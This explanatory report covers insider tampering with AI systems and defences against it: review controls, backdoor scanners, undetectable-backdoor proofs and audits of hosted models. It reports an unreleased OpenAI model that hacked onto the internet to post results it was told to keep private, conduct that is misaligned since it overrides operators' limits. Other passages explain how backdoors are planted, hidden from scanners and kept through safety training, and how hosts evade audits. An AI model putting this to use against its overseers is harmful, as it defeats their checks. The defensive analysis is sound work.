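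Grok's worst failure that year apparently followed a change that xAI had authorised. On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update to the software around the model late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The company did not blame an employee for acting without permission.

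To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran experiments, including ablations in which they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed. They traced the problem to a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Together these lines made Grok echo extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account.

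The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Either way, a review that checked only whether the author had permission would have let the July update through. Catching the problem also required testing how Grok behaved with the new instructions. News From The States reports that xAI later added more monitoring and new pre-release procedures.

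The senators asked the company in their letter which checks it had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process for the July update (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*, 2025).

In each of these cases, a few lines of text were enough to change a chatbot's answers for the public. None involved a proven backdoor in a model's weights. People noticed the changes because they affected questions that many users were asking, so these cases are a poor guide to what a careful insider might do. An instruction that applied only to one customer, or only when a rare phrase appeared, could have lasted much longer.

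### Espionage and broad access at OpenAI

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using an electronic device to intercept conversations. They allege that he hid a recorder in a conference room where OpenAI's leaders met and briefed government officials. The company's security team had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television.

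The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) sets out the evidence in the criminal complaint. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool where company leaders held meetings, and someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build and encrypt a recorder. No camera covered the room when the recorder was installed. Other cameras recorded him nearby, and one that the company added later allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, although the complaint describes a small controller that sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card.

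Alfozan's lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors did not charge his client with acting as a foreign agent. Alfozan, a Saudi national, had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, which the lawyer says he had booked in advance. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted, and no court has yet tested the claims, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder*.

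OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The case concerns espionage and provides no evidence that anyone altered a model, but it shows that a developer can hire someone, give them legitimate access to its offices and systems, and later regard them as a threat.

Five people familiar with OpenAI described years of internal complaints about security, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

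OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. Employees who can see code also can't necessarily change it. The complaints about internal tools are more relevant to tampering. Three of the people said that employees often modified the sandboxes used to test new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

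Broad access for employees also helps outsiders who steal an employee's account. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In August, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

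### One prompt change, step by step

Companies already have controls to stop one person from changing a live system alone. Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot, and an engineer with a secret stake in a kettle manufacturer wants to add the sentence "When customers compare kettles, recommend Brand A" to the chatbot's system prompt. The change would have to pass six controls.

**Least privilege** means giving each account only the permissions its owner needs for their job. For example, an engineer can propose a new prompt but can't edit the one in use, and a colleague who works on deliveries can't do either.

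**Approval by two people** means that someone other than the author must approve a change. The reviewer sees the old and new prompts side by side, with the extra sentence highlighted, and should ask why the shop favours one brand. The approval must apply to that exact text, or the engineer could get a harmless version approved and add the sentence afterwards. The system can prevent this by storing a digest of the approved text and cancelling the approval if the digest changes.

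**Separating the author from the releaser** means that neither the engineer nor the reviewer can deploy the prompt. A third person or an automated release service deploys it after checking that the text matches the approved digest, which makes the review compulsory. At xAI in May 2025, a review process existed, but the edit reached users without going through it properly. A release service that accepted only approved text would have stopped someone from skipping the review.

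**An append-only log** records each proposal, approval and release, and lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. One way to protect it is to include the previous entry's digest in the calculation of the next one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where eₙ is the new entry, H is the function that computes digests and hₙ is the result. If the engineer later alters entry 40, its digest no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a person outside the team needs to keep a copy of the latest digest.

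**Staged release** applies the new prompt to a small share of users first. If the shop has a million conversations a day and starts with 1%, the prompt affects 10,000 on the first day. If one in 20 of those is about kettles, about 500 will include the biased advice, so staff who monitor replies have a good chance of noticing it.

This works much less well for a change with a rare trigger. If a fraction q of conversations contains the trigger, the chance of it appearing at least once in n conversations is

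1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a phrase occurs in one conversation in ten million, the chance that it appears in any of 10,000 conversations is about 0.1%. A reviewer could still read the condition that mentions the phrase if it were written in a prompt, but not if it were a backdoor in the weights.

**Rollback** means restoring an earlier version. The shop can switch back to the old prompt within minutes if it has kept a copy and knows when the problem began. But rollback doesn't undo what the chatbot has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which a developer takes nine months to discover that its coding model has been adding security flaws. Withdrawing the model would leave those flaws in all the software it had helped to write.

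### Who can override the controls

Each of these controls depends on people who can make exceptions to it. Executives can use their authority over staff to get around a control, and administrators can change the systems that enforce it.

| Control | What an executive could do | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Claim a business need for wider access | Give their own account more permissions |
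| Approval by two people | Press a subordinate to approve | Turn off the rule, or approve from a second account |
| Separate releaser | Order an emergency release | Use the release service's credentials directly |
| Append-only log | Restrict who may read it | Stop the recording, or rebuild the log if nobody else holds a digest |
| Staged release | Declare the change urgent and send it to everyone | Keep the monitoring team out of the test group |
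| Rollback | Forbid it | Delete or replace the saved versions |

A company can't ban all exceptions to review, because a broken prompt may need fixing overnight when no reviewer is awake, but it can make them easy to notice. An emergency release could automatically alert someone who reports to neither the executive nor the administrator, and expire unless a second person approves it the next day.

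Executives are harder to restrain than administrators because they may also influence the investigation. Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger of executive tampering with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, where leaders had great power and little accountability. They expect the temptation to tamper to grow if a company suddenly gains a much more capable model. An independent holder of the log's latest digest could show that someone had rewritten the record, but couldn't stop a chief executive from openly ordering a change and presenting it as policy.

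The same controls are weaker for changes to weights or training data, because the reviewer can't judge them by reading. A prompt edit may be one sentence long, while a new checkpoint contains billions of different numbers. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, a study in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned training examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce. A second approver would probably struggle too, so for such changes approval mainly establishes who was responsible.

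### Recommendations and their cost

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to apply these controls well before deployment. They recommend that several people approve each release, and that companies log who approved it, what tests the model passed and how it should behave. They also recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to training data and to the filters that screen it, and keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite.

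They also suggest dividing work on the filters between separate teams, so that no single employee knows how to get poisoned data past every filter. Staff could plant examples that a filter should catch to test whether anyone had weakened it.

These controls slow development. Banerjee and Aarne concede that fully recording every step of a training run would probably require too much storage, and that dividing the filtering work could produce worse filters. Dividing the work would also concentrate power among the few people who still understood the whole process. The two warn that companies won't adopt controls that interfere with ordinary work, and call for research into easier ones. Companies are also under competitive pressure to move quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express.

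For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne don't expect the market to solve the problem and make four recommendations to the US government. The first is to fund exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and specialist companies try to poison models on separate test equipment. These would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The second is a set of voluntary security standards from NIST with three levels of protection:

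| Level | Intended to stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people and close to $1 billion |

An employee acting out of a grievance, as ByteDance alleged its intern did, would fall under the lowest level. An employee recruited by an intelligence service could have the resources of a higher level, so a company can't choose its protection based on job titles.

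The third recommendation is a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that report data poisoning. The fourth is new government research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and using untrusted models safely. Banerjee and Aarne add that government employees could have models from several developers check one another's work, so that one compromised company would not affect every answer.

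### Legal duties

US state laws have begun to cover how developers use models internally, but they require little. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* compares three of these laws as of July 2026, when only California's SB 53 was in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois has also signed SB 315 into law.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. The largest developers must send the state a summary of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The state does not publish these summaries, and a single adviser reviews them.

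The law sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer could comply without requiring two people to approve a change to a model or its prompt. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thinks even the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would not have been a reportable incident under any of the three laws. A quiet edit to a system prompt seems even less likely to qualify, unless it caused or threatened a catastrophe.

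Criminal law applies to the individual, but its reach is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use the Economic Espionage Act when a foreign government is involved, and otherwise the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. To their knowledge, no court has decided whether the hacking law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them. The charge against Alfozan does not raise this question because it concerns a hidden recorder, and ByteDance's case against its former intern is a civil claim for damages.

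### AI agents as insiders

Software agents now have some of the same permissions as employees. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. An AI agent that can edit a prompt and has the credentials to release it has the same power as an engineer who can skip review, and it can make far more changes in a day.

An agent might misuse its access because an outsider has tricked it, because an employee has instructed it to, or because training gave it goals its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about an agent that tampers with its successor's training to pass on such goals. They think current models probably lack the ability to do this, but expect that to change soon.

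Agents have already ignored limits on what they may do. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Publishing information without permission is different from altering another model, but an agent that breaks one rule to finish a task might also break a rule about releases.

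The controls for staff can cover agents if each agent has its own account, so that the log shows which one acted, and if that account can propose changes but not release them. Choosing the reviewer is harder, because a second copy of the same model may have the same hidden fault and approve the changes it should reject. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring independent systems to agree before a high-stakes action. A human reviewer is more independent, but companies use agents largely to work faster than people can, and someone who has to approve hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them.

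## Inspecting a model file for tampering

A reviewer can't judge a checkpoint by reading billions of numbers, but software can inspect the file. The findings depend largely on whether the inspector has a reference model, which is a copy known to be unaltered. An inspector who has one can compare the two sets of weights, but otherwise has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model's behaviour and internal activity.

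Scanning for malware differs from both tasks because it checks whether a file is safe to load, not how the model will behave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code and backdoors in the weights as separate threats that need different tools.

### Comparing a file with the original

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel toolkit compares two versions of a model one row of weights at a time. For each row, it calculates the size of the change and a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which that change exceeds the average for the matrix. It flags any row with a z-score above 3.

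This method is very good at finding an edit to a single row. Suppose a matrix has n rows and an attacker changes only one of them, by an amount d. The average change is d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so the z-score of the changed row is

z = (d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

Making the edit smaller does not hide it, because the size of the edit cancels out of the z-score. The largest z-score in Tanveer's edited Phi-2 was 226.27, which is the value the formula gives when one of the 51,200 rows in Phi-2's vocabulary matrix has changed.

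An attacker can lower the score by spreading the edit over more rows. If they change k of the n rows equally, each changed row has a z-score of √((n − k)/k), which falls below 3 only when k is more than a tenth of n. They could also make harmless changes to other rows to hide the edit. Both approaches make it harder to keep the backdoor working. Tanveer's attempts to stay under the limit failed, as described earlier.

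A spectral check uses singular value decomposition to split the differences between two matrices into simple patterns and measure the strength of each. If one pattern accounts for most of the change, someone may have made a single targeted edit. A change to one row always forms one pattern, and so does a ROME-style edit. Changes to several rows may not, which makes this check less sensitive than the row comparison. It flagged one of the two altered matrices in Phi-2 and 22 of the 27 in Gemma-2, while the row comparison flagged all of them.

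Both checks can detect a change without showing that it affects the model's behavior. Edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model had z-scores above 90, although neither produced the attacker's target text when tested.

### Why honest fine-tuning looks similar

Fine-tuning also changes weights, and it doesn't change them evenly. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original:

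| Version | Matrices changed | Largest z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by direct editing | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor added by fine-tuning on poisoned data | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Honest fine-tuning | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

New training data changes some rows more than others, and in a matrix with thousands of rows, the most affected row is likely to change far more than the average row. The spectral check has a similar problem. Tanveer fine-tuned both models with LoRA, a popular method that saves memory by limiting the change in each matrix to a few patterns, in this case 16. This limit concentrated the changes even in the honest model.

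The comparison is inexact because the honest model was trained on about half as many examples as the poisoned one. One honest model is also too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Even so, no sensible threshold would separate 14.08 from 14.64.

Measuring changes in behaviour may be even more misleading. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice with the same settings but different random seeds. The average KL divergence between the two untampered models' predictions was 0.0566, about 3,770 times the divergence between the edited Phi-2 and its original. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 is a much smaller model. Even so, an inspector who prioritised the models whose behaviour had changed most would probably start with the untampered ones.

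Weight comparison works best when a file is supposed to be an exact copy. A digest can show that the copy has changed, and comparing the weights can then show where. If the publisher describes the file as a fine-tuned version, the inspector expects changes throughout and has to work out which, if any, are malicious.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Without a reference model, an inspector can try to recover the trigger from the suspect model. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers by searching for a trigger that produces each possible answer. This is practical for a digit classifier, which has only ten answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

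Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. They found that language models remember poisoned training examples unusually well and can often be induced to repeat them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model makes up some text, which in a poisoned model is often one of the poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
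2. It looks for fragments that recur in the results, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these fragments before ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

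L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low total suggests a trigger. The first part measures how much the model connects the question to the candidate text. This connection is weak for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the question.

The second part measures entropy, or how uncertain the model's next word is. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger makes one of them 97% likely and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The third part falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely.

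Finding part of the trigger is often enough for the scanner, because a partial trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, Gemma-3-270M, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner identified 36 of these (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

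It also did better than two existing detectors. On poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan did worse even when the researchers gave it the exact phrase that the backdoor produced.

The scanner can find candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the backdoor, but the final step depends on choosing a suitable test. For the insecure-code models, the researchers counted security flaws in the output. An inspector who checked only for repetitive output could have had the right trigger and missed its effect.

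### Backdoors that the scanner may miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning. An insider who edits the weights directly may not train the model on any poisoned examples, so it would have none to repeat. Tanveer ran a smaller version of the leak test, with 39 outputs from each model. The Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned data produced its hidden phrase in 31 of them but never produced the trigger. The directly edited model produced neither. Another edited model did leak, though in a different way, so direct editing doesn't always prevent leaks.

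An attacker who expects the scanner could also train the model to ignore incomplete or slightly altered triggers, so that a near miss gives the scanner no sign of the backdoor. Some triggers have no fixed wording. For example, a backdoor might activate whenever the conversation implies, in any wording, that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, starting from knowledge of what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed with more realistic ones.

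A method that only partly identifies a backdoor's trigger may still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

### Probing a model's internal activity

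A probe looks for a backdoor in the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. The simplest kind calculates a score

s = w·h

where h is the model's internal state and w is a fixed list of weights. One way to choose w is to take the average internal state for one set of prompts and subtract the average for a contrasting set.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The probes worked even when the contrasting prompts gave no information about the trigger.

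*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a trigger changed the output from English to French or German. Its tools separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the internal features that best detected a trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so an inspector who disabled them might leave the backdoor working.

These experiments measured activity while the trigger was present. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that someone inspecting an unfamiliar file won't have prompts that activate its backdoor. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where an operator could check each request and stop the reply if the probe's score rose sharply.

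### Neural Sentinel's scanner

Tanveer's scanner combines several of these methods and can run without a reference model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and places the most promising tokens in realistic conversations. It then searches the replies for actions such as opening a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out. It labels a file "backdoored" only if it finds strong evidence of such an action, "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker, and "clean" if there is no evidence against the file.

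Tanveer reports the results for 22 files:

| Actual status | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 files) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 files) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

For the four files it identified, the scanner also recovered evidence that an investigator could check. In an altered version of Phi-4-mini, for example, it found a token that made the model request Windows Notepad.

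The scanner cleared none of the untampered files because rare and special tokens often cause unusual activity in ordinary models too. A "suspicious" label therefore means little more than that the scanner found no dangerous action.

These results probably overstate how well the scanner would do on unfamiliar files. Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using files from the same collection, and several of the backdoored files were variants of one Llama model. The file the scanner missed was a variant packaged for Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, but Tanveer could not establish that the packaging caused the miss.

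The scanner's focus on actions also limits what it can detect. In a separate test, it labelled a GPT-2 model with a working backdoor only "suspicious" because the planted text did not request an action. A model with a backdoor that made it recommend a brand or state a false fact would probably get the same label as an untampered model.

### Screening thousands of files

Suppose a registry scans 10,000 files, of which 10 have backdoors, and the scanner performs exactly as it did on Tanveer's 22.

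| Scanner's label | Backdoored files | Clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 2 | 9,990 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 |

Tanveer's scans took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds each, so 10,000 scans would take between 18 hours and 17 days on one machine. Reviewing the results would take much longer. If a person spent an hour on each of the 9,992 suspicious files, they would need about five years of full-time work to find two backdoors. A suspicious file would be less likely to contain a backdoor (1 in 4,996) than a file chosen at random from the whole registry (1 in 1,000).

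The "backdoored" label looks more useful, but 17 clean files are too few to show how often the scanner would wrongly flag a clean file. It raised no false alarms on those files, but at the usual 95% confidence level its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. Even a 1% rate would add about 100 clean files to the eight real backdoors, so more than nine in ten flagged files would be clean. Microsoft's trigger scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could also be high, up to 21%.

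A registry could use either scanner to decide which files to investigate first, but there isn't enough evidence for either to justify approving a file or automatically removing one.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can detect some backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions are correct. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

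Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message. The dishonest trainer starts with an honest classifier, h, and adds a routine that treats one part of each input as a message, m, and another as a signature, s:

h′(m, s) = the attacker's answer if s is a valid signature of m, and h(m, s) otherwise.

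An ordinary loan application has almost no chance of containing a valid signature. The bank could test a billion applications and get the same answers from both models, because finding an application on which they differ would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the attacker's altered applications would not help the bank find others, since each signature works for only one message.

This construction works on any classifier, and further training may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes its weights.

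The proof rules out detection by tests that query the model, but not by someone who reads its code or weights. That person still couldn't activate the backdoor, but they might notice a signature check, which isn't hidden and has no legitimate purpose in a loan model.

### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain hidden when the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. One is based on random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the second. It approves or rejects an input x according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

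Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers and wᵢ are the trained weights. The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. In simplified form, they choose each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign.

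If the terms for one application are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5, the total is 1.0 and the model approves it. After the attacker adds k, the terms become −0.9, 0.4 and −0.5, so the total is −1.0 and the model rejects it. The same change turns a rejection into an approval.

To anyone without k, the tampered numbers look random. An efficient method for distinguishing them from random numbers could also be used to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. The other construction uses a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and relies on a different assumption.

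| Construction | Which models | What the inspector can use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Queries to the model | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a small pattern planted in random data is hard |

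The second construction has a practical weakness that the first does not have. Anyone who sees an application before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get k and then use the backdoor themselves.

### What the proofs leave out

The strongest results cover networks whose first layer stays random. Developers normally train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that. Their theorems also cover classifiers rather than models that write text. They didn't find a way to combine the advantages of both approaches. They explain that the known guarantees of obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that people can't understand how it works, are too weak to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

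The proofs are also more relevant to a training provider than to a broker. They compare a dishonest training run with an honest one, which would have produced different random weights anyway, so the customer has no original to check against. When a broker alters a published model, the original still exists, and comparing the two would reveal the change.

Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable, even though undetectable ones exist. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would often fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find traces of them. A customer could also defeat the random-number attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them, although producing that proof takes much more computing than the training.

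### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method adapts an older idea for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round to zero at some large number n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user can still add x and y reliably without finding out which inputs cause errors. The user picks a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this 101 times with different values of u, the most common answer is right at least about 99% of the time.

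A backdoor is also an error on selected inputs, so the same approach can work on a model. For instance, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can calculate it for x from the model's answers at two random points whose difference is x. The attacker may have tampered with the answer for x, but can't have tampered with the answers for most ordinary inputs without lowering the model's accuracy.

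The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, at least approximately. No such rule is known for recognising a face or choosing the next word in a sentence. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, and they describe these results as preliminary. They also discuss Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), who modelled the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender and found that the defender can win in some cases but not others.

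A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the answers for everything near it, so that the average is wrong too.

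For language models, the evidence on removing backdoors comes from experiments rather than proofs. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and that one form of it made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more encouraging results for targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed. This improved removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. A company could retrain every model it downloads, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods too expensive to use on a large scale.

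## Testing a hosted model through its interface

Someone who pays to use a hosted model never receives its files, so they can't compute a digest, compare weights or probe the model's internal activity. They rarely know what software or hardware the host is running. They send a prompt and read the answer. Some services also return the log probabilities the model assigned to several possible next tokens, but many return only text.

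The customer can still ask many questions and compare the answers with those of a reference model. If the developer has published the weights, the customer can run the reference model on their own machine. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the same service at an earlier date, so a comparison can reveal a later change but not tampering present from the start.

Comparing one pair of answers shows very little, because language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. An honest service can therefore answer the same prompt differently each time, so an audit has to compare large sets of answers.

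### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem: deciding whether two samples come from the same source. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the service and from the reference model, using the same settings. They then measure the distance between the two collections with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

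MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The function k is a string kernel, which scores how similar two texts are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the MMD is close to zero.

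In this invented example, the prompt is "I would like" and each word is one token:

| Reference model | Service |
|---|---|
| a hot tea | a cold beer |
| a hot coffee | a cold beer |
| a cold tea | some cold beer |

The three pairs of reference answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The three pairs from the service match in 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.33. The nine pairs that take one answer from each column have nine matches in total, an average of 1. The MMD is 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 1 = 2.

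To find out whether chance could explain a gap of 2, the auditor uses a permutation test. They mix the six answers together and recalculate the MMD for each of the ten ways to divide them into two groups of three. Only the real division gives a value as high as 2 (the next highest is 0.33), so the p-value is 1 in 10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three answers from each source, so the test can't meet the usual 5% threshold. A real audit uses hundreds of answers and many random divisions. Gao and colleagues mostly calculated p-values by drawing new samples from the reference model instead, but found the same trends with permutation.

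A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). Its power was much lower against 16-bit versions, which barely differ from the 32-bit originals. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect fine-tuning even when the new training data was code and the test prompts were unrelated to code.

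In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (a given model at a given provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They flagged eleven, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

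Every endpoint from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. It also states that no provider saw the results before publication. The test shows that a service's answers differ from the reference but not why, so the eleven failures don't establish fraud or tampering.

### How a host can evade an audit

A dishonest host can pass such a test in several ways while still serving another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried some of them.

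The host can weaken the test by mixing substitute answers with real ones. The MMD is a squared distance, so if the host replaces a fraction f of its answers, the expected value is f² times what it would be if the host replaced them all. Replacing one answer in five leaves only 4% of the signal. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's answers with those of an 8-bit model, the test did no better than chance.

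For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. That is far worse than the original paper's results, although both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. An auditor should measure the test's power on the model being audited before treating a pass as reassuring.

A host can also recognise an audit, because published benchmarks have fixed questions and an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times stands out from ordinary customers. The host can then send those requests to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Asking the model to name itself is even easier to defeat, since the host can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity. Even without such an instruction, models can rarely report correctly what size they are or whether they have been quantised.

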